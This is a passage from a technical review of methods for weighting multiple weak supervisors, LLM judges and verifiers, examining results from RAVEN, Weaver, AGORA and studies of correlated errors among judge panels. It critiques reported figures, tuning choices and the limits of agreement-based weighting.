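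RAVEN also uses a different loss here, DPO-R. Jeon and colleagues report no run that combines DPO-R with fixed, equal weights, so the improvement could come from the loss. As the previous section showed, a reward model's weight under DPO-R doesn't reliably rise when that model agrees with the student, so a higher win rate is weak evidence about whether RAVEN gave more weight to the better reward models.

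### What the weights contribute

On the WILDS images, Jeon and colleagues did test the parts of the method separately. All these students had three supervisors:

| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, all items | 49.6% | 72.2% | 27.5% | 49.8% |
| Equal weights, easy items only | 50.3% | 71.7% | 28.4% | 50.1% |
| Equal weights, easy items and then all | 49.8% | 74.1% | 27.7% | 50.5% |
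| Learned weights, all items | 52.1% | 72.3% | 29.8% | 51.4% |
| Learned weights, easy items and then all | 50.3% | 75.1% | 27.2% | 50.9% |
| RAVEN (weights fixed on easy items, then learned on all) | 52.8% | 73.7% | 29.5% | 52.0% |

Learning the weights added 1.6 points on average without the warm-up and 1.5 points with it. Going from one supervisor to three with equal weights had already added 3.0 points, so having several supervisors helped more than learning their weights.

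It is unclear whether learning the weights helped on Camelyon17, because the results for equal weights are inconsistent. Equal weights after the warm-up give an accuracy of 74.05% and a PGR of 17.24%, but that accuracy should give a PGR of about 23%. Learning the weights made the student slightly worse if the accuracy is right, but improved it by about 1.4 points if the PGR is right.

The fifth row supports fixing the weights during the warm-up. When the weights could change on the easy items, the average score was lower than with no warm-up, and the FMoW score was lower than with equal weights. A plausible reason is that all the supervisors choose the same class on easy items, so their costs differ mainly because some are more confident than others. The weights would then move toward the most confident supervisor before the student had learned much. On Camelyon17, however, this version had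 the best score in the table.

A single weight per supervisor also ignores differences between items. Jeon and colleagues found that different supervisors did best on different wildlife cameras, which suggests that the weights should vary. But when they learned a separate set of weights for every image, the average accuracy was 50.1%, barely better than with equal weights. They attribute this to the optimization being harder. On iWildCam, this version has more than 31,000 weights. The three weights for each image depend only on how well the labels fit the student's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

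In another version, a small neural network computed the weights, apparently from the student's features for each image. It averaged 52.9%, against 52.8% for ordinary RAVEN in the same test. Varying the weights from image to image therefore did no harm when similar images had to receive similar weights, but it didn't help much.

### Does the best supervisor get the most weight?

RAVEN's weights are most useful when a developer can't tell in advance which supervisor will be accurate on the new data, which does happen. In *WILDS*, the accuracies of ten classifiers that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of 6.4 points on a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar Camelyon17 hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on an unfamiliar one.

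Jeon and colleagues first checked whether the choice of supervisor matters. They found a strong correlation between a supervisor's accuracy on the new data and the accuracy of a student trained on its labels. They then plotted how the weights changed during training, both for different groups of three supervisors and for the same group with different starting points for the student. They report that the most accurate supervisor usually ended with the highest weight.

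They call such a run a "hit" and any other run a "miss", but give no hit rate in the text or tables. We can infer a count only for FMoW, which had no misses. If that analysis covered the usual ten runs, all ten were hits, far more than the one in three expected by chance. But because consecutive runs shared supervisors, ten hits could come from correctly identifying as few as four different supervisors. For iWildCam and Camelyon17, we know only that both hits and misses occurred.

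Counting hits is also a weak test. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 count as a hit if the first supervisor is the best, even though they are almost equal. The other two supervisors don't have to be in the right order, and a miss counts the same whether the chosen supervisor is nearly as good as the best or much worse.

Jeon and colleagues do compare how much the supervisors' accuracies varied in the two cases. These are the standard deviations in percentage points:

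| | Hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 7.11 | 9.82 |
| Camelyon17 | 3.38 | 6.91 |
| Average | 5.24 | 8.36 |

We might expect the opposite, because when accuracies are further apart, the best supervisor should be easier to find and choosing the wrong one can reduce accuracy more. Jeon and colleagues don't explain the pattern.

One possible explanation is that the spread can be large whether or not the best supervisor is in the majority. Accuracies of 56%, 54% and 38% have the same standard deviation, 9.9 points, as accuracies of 56%, 40% and 38%. The average label is likely to resemble the best supervisor's in the first group, as RAVEN's theoretical argument requires, but it may not in the second.

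The warm-up could also fail when one supervisor breaks down on the new data. Suppose half of the tissue patches contain a tumor and two supervisors are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A third answers "no tumor" for 95% of patches, whatever they show, so its accuracy is 50% and the spread is large. Then 95% of the easy items have the label "no tumor", and a student that warms up on them may learn to give that answer too often. It would then agree with the broken supervisor, whose weight would rise. Checking whether this happened would require the supervisors' confusion matrices, which Jeon and colleagues don't report.

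The pattern might also be due to chance, since the sample is small. We don't know how many misses there were, and one unusual supervisor could appear in three consecutive runs and account for several of them.

Jeon and colleagues also compared RAVEN with an oracle that uses correct labels to find the most accurate supervisor and trains the student on that supervisor alone:

| | Equal weights | Best supervisor only | RAVEN |
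|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 49.56% | 53.18% | 52.79% |
| Camelyon17 | 72.18% | 73.23% | 73.67% |
| FMoW | 27.54% | 28.58% | 29.46% |
| Average | 49.76% | 51.66% | 51.97% |

RAVEN matched the oracle without the correct labels that the oracle used, which is the best evidence that the weights are useful. But a good mixture of several supervisors could produce an equally good student, so the result doesn't prove that the weights identified the best one. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN beat equal weights even when it did not rely on the best supervisor, though they give no figures for those runs. RAVEN's 0.31-point lead over the oracle is smaller than the 0.6 points that the warm-up added to learned weights on average. The oracle's student had no warm-up, because the easy items are defined by agreement among supervisors and the oracle uses only one.

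Research on blood-cell images gives some independent support for the idea that agreement can identify the more accurate models. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares ways to choose between pretrained image models when the equipment changes. A model's average agreement with the others on unlabelled new images correlated at 0.88 with its true performance, compared with 0.27 for its accuracy on the original images. RAVEN's weights also depend on agreement, but they use each supervisor's agreement with a student that has learned from all the supervisors.

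The agreement tests used equal numbers of each cell type. Another label-free measure, based on how a model's predictions are spread across classes, failed when some types were much more common than others, and the researchers did not test agreement with such imbalances. Wildlife cameras differ greatly in which animals they photograph, so this uncertainty matters for data like iWildCam.

### More varied supervisors

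Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that different random seeds may not capture the differences between human experts. They therefore ran two further tests. One combined three network designs, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. The other used five or seven copies of AlexNet, each trained on a different group of cameras, hospitals or time periods. "Evidential" is the method of Cui and colleagues with equal preset weights:

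| | Equal weights | Evidential | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different designs: iWildCam | 49.6% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Different designs: Camelyon17 | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.9% |
| Different designs: FMoW | 18.6% | 19.1% | 24.3% |
| Different training data: iWildCam | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Different training data: Camelyon17 | 69.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| Different training data: FMoW | 24.0% | 23.5% | 26.0% |

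When the supervisors differed in design, RAVEN's average PGR was 81% higher than the evidential method's (9.65% against 5.33%), but nearly all of the advantage came from FMoW, and RAVEN did slightly worse on iWildCam. When the supervisors differed in training data, the paper's text reports a 24% gain in PGR, but its table gives 10.49% against 7.76%, which is a 35% gain. RAVEN's accuracy was about one point higher on average.

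The weight plots and the hit-and-miss analysis cover only supervisors that differ in their seeds, so they don't show which supervisor RAVEN weighted most when the designs differed. This gap matters because supervisors with different designs may also differ in confidence, and RAVEN's loss function favors confident ones.

A final set of experiments used eight other pairs of weak and strong models on images and text. RAVEN had the highest average PGR for every pair, but its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points and was less than one point for half the pairs. All the RAVEN results in this section come from the group that designed it.

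### The labels used for tuning

Jeon and colleagues don't say whether the validation loss they used to choose RAVEN's settings was computed with correct labels or weak ones. For the WILDS images, the validation set was 10% of the new data.

If the loss was computed on the combined weak labels, it would be a poor guide for choosing settings. The three supervisors in the previous section had losses of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60. Equal weights give a combined loss of 0.52, and putting all the weight on the first supervisor gives 0.40, even though the student is the same. A setting that lets the weights move faster can therefore look better without improving the student.

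If the tuning used correct labels, it could have favored settings that moved the weights toward good supervisors, even though the weight updates never used those labels. For images, the published ranges allow 192 combinations of settings for RAVEN, compared with 16 for a student with equal weights, so RAVEN had more chances to benefit from such tuning. The effect can be large. In *WILDS*, classifiers tuned with correct labels from one new hospital scored 70.3% on another, while those tuned on familiar hospitals scored 65.8%, although results varied widely between seeds.

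Earlier research disagrees about how well tuning works without correct labels. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested five ways of training on weak labels across eight text datasets. All five beat the weak labels when tuned with correct labels. When tuned with weak labels instead, the methods that could run this way barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

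*crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with labels from human annotators. The study tested 13 methods on 35 versions of five datasets, with 50 combinations of settings for each method. Tuning on the annotators' noisy labels gave results fairly close to those from tuning on correct labels. Methods that estimate each annotator's reliability consistently beat a student trained on the majority vote, whichever labels were used for tuning. But the ranking of those methods changed with the tuning labels, so a small lead like RAVEN's over its closest rivals might depend on how the researchers chose the settings.

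## Do learned weights help with LLM judges and verifiers?

RAVEN's weights affect its scores only through a student, so it is hard to tell how much the weights contribute. Researchers can test weights more directly with LLM judges and verifiers. A judge is a language model that rates or compares texts, and a verifier scores how likely an answer is to be correct. Developers combine several judges or verifiers to pick the best output or to rank systems. If the answers can be checked, or people have rated the same texts, researchers can test the combined scores without training a student.

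### Choosing among sampled answers

A language model that gets a question wrong on its first attempt may get it right on another. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) use this in Weaver, a system described in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. A model writes 100 answers to each question, 33 judges and reward models score every answer, and Weaver selects the answer with the best combined score. On three of the test sets, the best of these verifiers was on average 29 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

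Weaver combines them as follows:

1. It rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, since some verifiers answer yes or no and others give an unbounded number.
2. It turns each score into a yes-or-no vote by applying a threshold.
3. It removes verifiers that nearly always vote the same way. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, for example, it drops any verifier that votes yes on less than 20% or more than 80% of them.
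4. A label model estimates the sensitivity and specificity of the remaining verifiers from how often pairs of them vote alike, assuming conditional independence.
5. Bayes' rule gives each answer a probability of being correct, and Weaver selects the most probable one.

The main tests used mathematics problems (MATH500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and two sets of exam questions from many subjects (MMLU). Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers. The last row shows how often at least one of the 100 answers was correct, which is the limit for any way of selecting:

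| Selection method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Ten reward models, equal weights | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Full ensemble, equal weights | 92.4% | 66.2% | 95.1% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
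| Perfect verifier | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the second row majority voting, but the votes come from the 100 answers, not the verifiers. Weaver beats majority voting by 15.5 points and slightly outscores o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025 that averaged 86.7% with one answer per question.

In their main results, Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare Weaver with an equally weighted average of only the ten reward models that rank highest on a public leaderboard, and Weaver leads by 18.6 points. The fourth row comes from an appendix and is a much better test of the weights. Weaver scored 87.9% in that comparison, about 2.7 points ahead of equal weights. Most of this lead came from GPQA, where Weaver was ahead by 7 points, while equal weights did slightly better on MMLU College. Curves that Saad-Falcon and colleagues fit to their results imply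 a similar lead of about three points at 100 answers, both for these verifiers and for a set of verifiers with at most 8 billion parameters each.

Removing bad verifiers mattered more than that. Without step 3, Weaver's average was 79.4%, well below that of the full ensemble with equal weights. With step 3, the average in the same test was 85.2%, and the score on GPQA rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. A label model can evidently make results worse when some voters carry almost no information.

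Fitting separate label models for easy and hard questions had mixed results. With the larger models, going from one group of questions to five reduced the average from 85.8% to 79.3%. With the smaller models, searching over groupings and thresholds raised the average from 70.0% to 74.8%, but the search used correct labels to sort the questions by difficulty.

### The labels behind Weaver

Weaver is not free of correct labels. It uses them in two places:

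- Labels for 1% of the test questions, which is 5 to 10 questions per dataset, set the thresholds in step 2 and provide the share of correct answers that the label model needs.
- Labels from the benchmarks' training sets served to screen the reward models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues excluded any that ranked answers no better than chance.

The size of the labelled 1% is unclear. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe it both as 5 to 10 query-answer pairs and as 5 to 10 labelled queries. If it includes all 100 answers to each query, it contains 500 to 1,000 labels. Labelling 1% may also not be enough. In one test, the average rose from about 84% to 87% when the share of questions used to estimate the proportion of correct answers increased from 1% to 5%, and larger shares didn't raise it further. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 and no such estimate, the average was 79%.

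In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to do without labels. They first applied the method of Jaffe and colleagues, which estimates sensitivity and specificity from covariances, to Weaver's data. It did worse than equal weights in 7 of 10 settings. Their own method, FUSE, picks the thresholds that make the votes best fit the independence assumption, then fits the final weights to labels estimated from those votes. On this data, it was competitive with Weaver and clearly better than equal weights. The exception among their main tests was a set of olympiad problems, where Lee and colleagues say equal weights were effectively the best possible for the verifiers used.

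### Distilling the ensemble

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities from the question and answer alone. Using this model reduces the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

The Weaver paper reports that the small model keeps 98.7% of Weaver's performance, describing this once as a share of its accuracy and once as a share of its accuracy gain. Only the first description fits the detailed scores. After training on 80% of the questions, the small model averaged 86.0%, compared with 87.9% for the ensemble. It therefore kept 98% of the ensemble's accuracy but only about 90% of its gain over taking the first answer.

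The small model is a student trained on combined weak labels, so comparing it with a student trained on equal-weight scores tests whether better weights lead to a better student. The equal-weight student averaged 82.5%, about 3.5 points lower than the student trained with learned weights. This gap was slightly larger than the gap before distillation. With only 5% of the questions to train on, the two students did equally well, and neither beat taking the first answer.

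### Checking room and poster layouts

*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adapts Weaver to check whether a furnished room or a poster matches a written description. Language models are poor at judging such layouts directly, so GPT-5.4 wrote 50 short programs per task to do the checking. A program might test whether every chair faces the table. The label model used a user's labels for about 10 layouts per task, along with the programs' votes on unlabelled layouts.

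These are the average F1 scores on 13 room tasks and 13 poster tasks. The regression and the choice of a single best verifier relied on the labelled layouts alone:

| Weak verifiers | Equal votes | Logistic regression | Best single verifier | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, rooms | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Programs, posters | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| LLM judges given layout data, rooms | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
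| LLM judges given images, rooms | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LLM judges given layout data, posters | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| LLM judges given images, posters | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

When the voters were programs, Weaver had the best score, or tied for it, on 18 of the 26 tasks. Most of its lead on posters came from two tasks where it scored at least 0.90 and equal voting scored 0.06 and 0.20. Equal voting fails when many programs are too strict, because the strict programs outvote those that correctly accept a layout.

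With four LLM judges as voters, Weaver never beat equal votes and usually did worse. Zhang, Jones and colleagues note that Weaver needs voters that are better than random and that differ enough from each other. A small group of judges with poor spatial understanding may meet neither condition.

Weaver's original filter also failed on the programs. Zhang, Jones and colleagues replaced it with one that keeps a program only if it does well on the labelled layouts by at least one of three measures. The equal-vote baseline didn't use this filter, so some of Weaver's lead may come from the filter rather than the weights.

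The combined verifier was then used to guide a layout generator. When a room failed, the generator tried again using a list of the problems reported by the programs that had rejected it, sorted by the programs' estimated reliability. A human evaluator accepted 89.6% of the resulting rooms, compared with 23.4% without any verifier and 40.8% with a single LLM judge as the critic. This shows that the verifier is useful, but not whether learned weights are better than equal weights, because the comparison did not include an equal-weight version.

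### Turning ratings into weights

Many judges give ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for the coherence of a summary. The usual way to combine them is a plain mean. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, instead uses the *graded-response model*, which psychologists developed for test questions with ordered answers. It assumes that each item has a hidden quality θ, and that a judge gives it a rating of at least k with probability

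P(rating ≥ k) = σ(αθ − βₖ)

where σ is the logistic function. The thresholds βₖ describe how the judge uses the scale, and a lenient judge has low ones. The *discrimination* α describes how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality.

Suppose two judges both have a threshold of 0 for giving at least a 4, but one has α = 2 and the other has α = 0.2. The first gives at least a 4 to 88% of items one standard deviation better than average and to 12% of items one standard deviation worse. For the second, the figures are 55% and 45%, so its ratings are almost useless for telling better items from worse ones.

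AGORA estimates the qualities and the judges' parameters together by expectation-maximization, as Dawid–Skene does. The estimated quality of an item is then approximately a weighted average of the qualities that best explain each judge's rating, with weights

w = α² × v

The factor v is large when the item's quality is near one of the judge's thresholds, where a small difference in quality can change the rating. In the example, the first judge counts about 100 times as much as the second for an item exactly at the threshold.

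Like other methods based on agreement, these methods can give high weights to judges that share a bias. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) gives the example of a preference for long or fluent answers, which can't be distinguished from quality using the ratings alone. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias all the judges share.

Ahn tested AGORA on news summaries (SummEval), chat responses (Topical-Chat) and English–German translations (WMT22). He drew 100 random groups of five from ten language models, and scored each method by its rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 if both put the items in the same order. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest rating of each item, and the row below it leaves out the judge that agrees least with the others:

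| | SummEval, 50 items | SummEval, all 1,600 | Topical-Chat, 50 items | Topical-Chat, all 360 | WMT22, 50 items | WMT22, all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Mean without one judge | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
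| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA beat the mean by 0.005 to 0.027, and did so in at least 95% of the groups. The groups share the same ten judges, so this is weaker evidence than 100 independent trials would be.

Dawid–Skene was worse than the mean on all three benchmarks with 50 items and better on all three with the full data. On a five-point scale, it estimates 20 numbers for each judge because it ignores the order of the rating categories, and with 50 items it has only 50 ratings per judge to estimate them from. AGORA estimates five numbers per judge, the discrimination and four thresholds.

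Only some of AGORA's gain comes from the weights. A version that estimates the thresholds but gives all judges the same discrimination scored from 0.002 below the mean to 0.009 above it. Learning the discriminations added another 0.004 to 0.015. On SummEval and Topical-Chat, using ratings on related qualities added a further 0.004 to 0.011, since an incoherent summary is often less relevant.

Simple measures of agreement did nearly as well as AGORA. Ahn tried five, including weights based on each judge's average agreement with the others and the eigenvector weights of Parisi and colleagues. AGORA beat the best of the five by 0.006 to 0.016 on SummEval and Topical-Chat, but two of them beat AGORA by 0.001 to 0.002 on 50 WMT22 items.

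The best single judge of the ten, gemma-4-31B, also came close to AGORA's average for random groups of five, scoring 0.566, 0.704 and 0.432 on the full benchmarks. But a developer without human ratings wouldn't know to choose it. Choosing the judge that agreed most with the others gave only 0.560, 0.672 and 0.415.

### Comparing pairs of outputs

Judges often compare two outputs instead of rating each one. If a developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the probabilities from all the judges at once, the result is the same as averaging the judges' probabilities first, as Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, show. They therefore give each judge k its own parameter, σₖ, and model the probability that it prefers output i to output j as

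σ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the outputs' hidden scores. A small σₖ means that the judge responds strongly to differences between the scores, so 1/σₖ plays the same role as AGORA's discrimination. The method learns all these numbers from the comparisons alone, and it consistently beat plain averaging on tests with human ratings.

The learned parameters correlated strongly with how rarely a judge contradicts itself, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Consistency is useful evidence of reliability, but a judge can be perfectly consistent by always preferring the longer text. As in RAVEN, an overconfident judge can gain influence, because more extreme probabilities tend to give it a smaller σₖ.

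Ahn tested a similar model, with one discrimination parameter per judge, on win-or-lose verdicts derived from the ratings in his experiments. It scored 0.011 to 0.015 higher than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model on SummEval and Topical-Chat. On WMT22 it scored 0.001 higher with 50 items and 0.010 lower with all of them. This only partly tests Qian and colleagues' method, which uses the judges' probabilities and not just their verdicts.

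In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), weighted rankings matched or beat unweighted ones at every number of judges (up to 18) and comparisons tested. The advantage was largest when there were few judges or few comparisons. With many judges, a single unreliable judge has little effect on the average.

Another approach, SkillAggregation (2025), lets the weights depend on the item. A neural network learns the judges' weights without reference answers. Qian and colleagues object that the method relies on a task-specific encoder. Their own experiments suggest that one parameter per judge is often enough, even when the judges assess several qualities, such as coherence and relevance. Ahn disagrees and estimates a separate discrimination parameter for each quality, because the best judge of one quality can be among the worst judges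 of another.

### When weights are worth estimating

Weighting has a cost, because errors in the estimated weights reduce accuracy. Ahn calculates how many items it takes for the benefit to exceed this cost. He measures accuracy by the squared correlation between the combined score and the hidden quality. With N items, AGORA falls short of the best possible accuracy by about κ/N, where κ depends on the judges. The mean falls short by a fixed amount Δ, however many items there are. AGORA is therefore expected to be more accurate once N exceeds the *break-even size*:

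N_c = κ/Δ

Δ depends on how much the judges differ in reliability. In a simplified model, a judge's reliability is the correlation between its ratings and the hidden quality, and the variation δ is the standard deviation of the reliabilities divided by their average. If δ is small, Δ is proportional to δ², because small errors in the weights reduce accuracy very little and doubling the errors makes the loss about four times as large. The break-even size is therefore proportional to 1/δ².

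For five judges with reliabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, δ is 0.24. The best possible accuracy is 0.793, and the mean reaches 0.744. The break-even size is about 27 items under Ahn's formulas. If the reliabilities run only from 0.5 to 0.7, the variation is half as large and the break-even size is about 109 items. At the break-even size, learned weights and the mean are about equally likely to do better. In simulations of the first group, AGORA beat the mean in 47% of datasets with 25 items and in 96% of those with 100.

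The number of items needed also depends on the model. In one simulated case with a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene needed about 12 times as many items as a version of AGORA to get equally close to the best possible accuracy. With two possible ratings, the methods need the same number.

For the groups of real judges, Ahn estimated break-even sizes of 10 to 25 items by simulating new ratings from the fitted model. The results at 25 items roughly matched these estimates. AGORA beat the mean in eight of ten groups on SummEval and nine of ten on Topical-Chat, but only four of ten on WMT22, where the judges differed least. The break-even estimates assume that the judges' errors are independent given the hidden quality. If they aren't, more items won't necessarily help.

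Weights matter most when some of the judges are useless. Ahn added judges that rate at random to groups of five or seven real ones, with 50 items to score:

| Random judges added | SummEval: mean | SummEval: AGORA | Topical-Chat: mean | Topical-Chat: AGORA | WMT22: mean | WMT22: AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.523 | 0.550 | 0.721 | 0.732 | 0.441 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.550 | 0.685 | 0.731 | 0.382 | 0.438 |
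| 8 | 0.410 | 0.548 | 0.620 | 0.730 | 0.339 | 0.443 |

Adding eight random judges reduced the mean's correlation by about 0.1 on each benchmark and barely affected AGORA's. But random ratings are easy to detect because they don't agree with the other judges' ratings. A real judge with a consistent bias would be harder to detect.

Much of the benefit of weighting seems to come from excluding bad judges, not from weighting decent ones differently. On SummEval, leaving out the judge that agreed least gave about three quarters of AGORA's gain over the mean, but on Topical-Chat it gave less than a third. Weaver's filter improved results by more than Weaver's lead over equal weights. If all the judges work reasonably well, a developer can expect weighting to improve rank correlation by up to 0.03, or accuracy by about three points when selecting answers. With a few dozen items and judges of similar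 quality, the plain mean is the safer choice.

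## What happens when supervisors make the same mistakes?

Suppose supervisor A is right 80% of the time, while B and C are each right 60% of the time and always give the same answer, perhaps because they are one model with two slightly different prompts. The two classes are equally common, and A's errors are independent of theirs. A then agrees with each of the others on 56% of items. The agreement products are 0.12 for A and B, 0.12 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. Applying the usual calculation to A gives

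0.12 × 0.12 / 1 = 0.0144 = 0.12²

so A's estimated strength is 0.12 and its estimated accuracy is 56%. For B and C, the same step gives a strength of 1, which means they look perfect. The resulting weights always follow B and C, and the combined label is right 60% of the time, although A alone would be right 80% of the time.

More unlabelled data can't correct this, because every pattern of votes would be exactly as common if B and C really were perfect and A were right 56% of the time.

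Knowing the true accuracies would help, but it wouldn't be enough if there were more copies. With two copies, the log-odds weights would be 1.39 for A and 0.41 for each of the others, so A would decide. Four copies would have a combined weight of 1.62 and outvote A, even though each weight is correct for that supervisor on its own. *Snorkel* (2017), the paper on the label-model software, calls this "double counting".

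*Snorkel* also gives a more extreme example of misjudged accuracy. Five rules are identical and right half the time, while five others are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the identical rules' accuracy at 100% and the others' at 50%. The identical rules get the higher estimate because they never disagree with each other, while any two of the other rules disagree on about 2% of items.

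A student trained on the average label has the same problem. When A disagrees with B and C, the average gives two thirds of the probability to B and C's answer. If the student reproduces this average, RAVEN's loss is 0.18 for B and C and 0.48 for A, so weight moves toward B and C.

RAVEN's warm-up may prevent this, depending on whether the student can predict from its features where B and C are wrong. All three supervisors agree on 56% of items, and their shared answer is right on 86% of those. If the mistakes of B and C follow no pattern in the student's features, the student can learn the task from these labels and will then favor A. But suppose B and C are wrong on exactly the photographs that contain snow, which make up 40% of the data. All three then agree on a snowy photograph only when A is wrong too, so every snowy photograph in the warm-up has the wrong label. A student that can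 recognize snow will learn the mistake before RAVEN changes any supervisor's weight.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports a similar case, in which thirteen AI agents answered 160 exam questions from MMLU. Six agents were versions of the same Llama model and were right 43–49% of the time, four were versions of Qwen2.5 (76–83%), and three were unrelated models (61–63%). Dawid–Skene gave the Llama group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions and scored 50.0%, compared with 62.4% for majority vote. Its estimates of the agents' reliability had a rank correlation of −0.62 with their true accuracy. The same program beat majority vote on 13 simulated agents with independent errors, so the shared mistakes caused the failure.

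### Nine judges, about two votes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two hypotheses. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and their majority label counted as correct.

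Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and computed the correlation between the errors of every pair. On MNLI, the average was 0.391. If k judges have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation r, the share of judges that are wrong varies as much from item to item as it would with

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. For this panel, the number of *effective votes* is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges already provide 1.96, and no number of similar judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

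To estimate how much shared errors reduce accuracy, Kohli simulated nine judges with the same confusion matrices as the real ones but independent errors. The simulation used separate matrices for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, to account for some items being harder than others. The simulated panel scored 94.0% on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

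Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or sampling more randomly left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies wouldn't have helped much either. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies.

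Other panels show similar numbers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6 effective votes. Family mattered more there, with an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 in a group of 13 judges. At those levels, any number of such judges would provide at most about 2.0 or 1.4 effective votes. However, the *RoPoLL* correlations seem to be between scores, and accurate judges' scores correlate even when their errors don't.

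Correlation also makes unanimous mistakes far more common. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they are all wrong on about one item in 20 million. In the simulations in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), moderate correlation raised this rate to between one in 2,000 and one in 70.

### Why better weights barely helped

Kohli also tried several ways of combining the nine judges' votes. RewardBench is a fourth test, in which the judges chose the better of two responses. Only majority vote and Dawid–Skene work without correct labels:

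| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Weighted by accuracy | Weighted using error correlations | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

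Dawid–Skene was worse than majority vote on MNLI, better on AlphaNLI and about equal on the other two. Kohli concludes that the stable methods close at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, and that no weighting scheme can do much better because the votes contain too little information.

The SNLI results contradict the stronger part of that conclusion, because they show that the votes contained more information than the tested weights extracted. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it scored 84.2%, closing 46% of the gap. It closed 33% of the gap on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench.

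Weighting by accuracy was a poor test because it hardly changes the vote. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%. With these as weights, the four best judges together can't outvote the five worst, so the weights matter only in ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items. For the best judge to outvote eight others on SNLI, its weight would have to exceed all of theirs combined. Such a large weight can be right if the eight mostly repeat each other's mistakes, but whether they do can't be determined from accuracies alone.

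However, comparing the best judge with methods that don't use correct labels is unfair, because Kohli needed those labels to identify it. The best judge also varied by dataset (Qwen3-32B on MNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench), so a developer without labels might have picked a worse one. Choosing the top scorer among nine on the same items used to report its score also inflates that score slightly, though hardly by the 6.5 points that separate it from the panel on SNLI.

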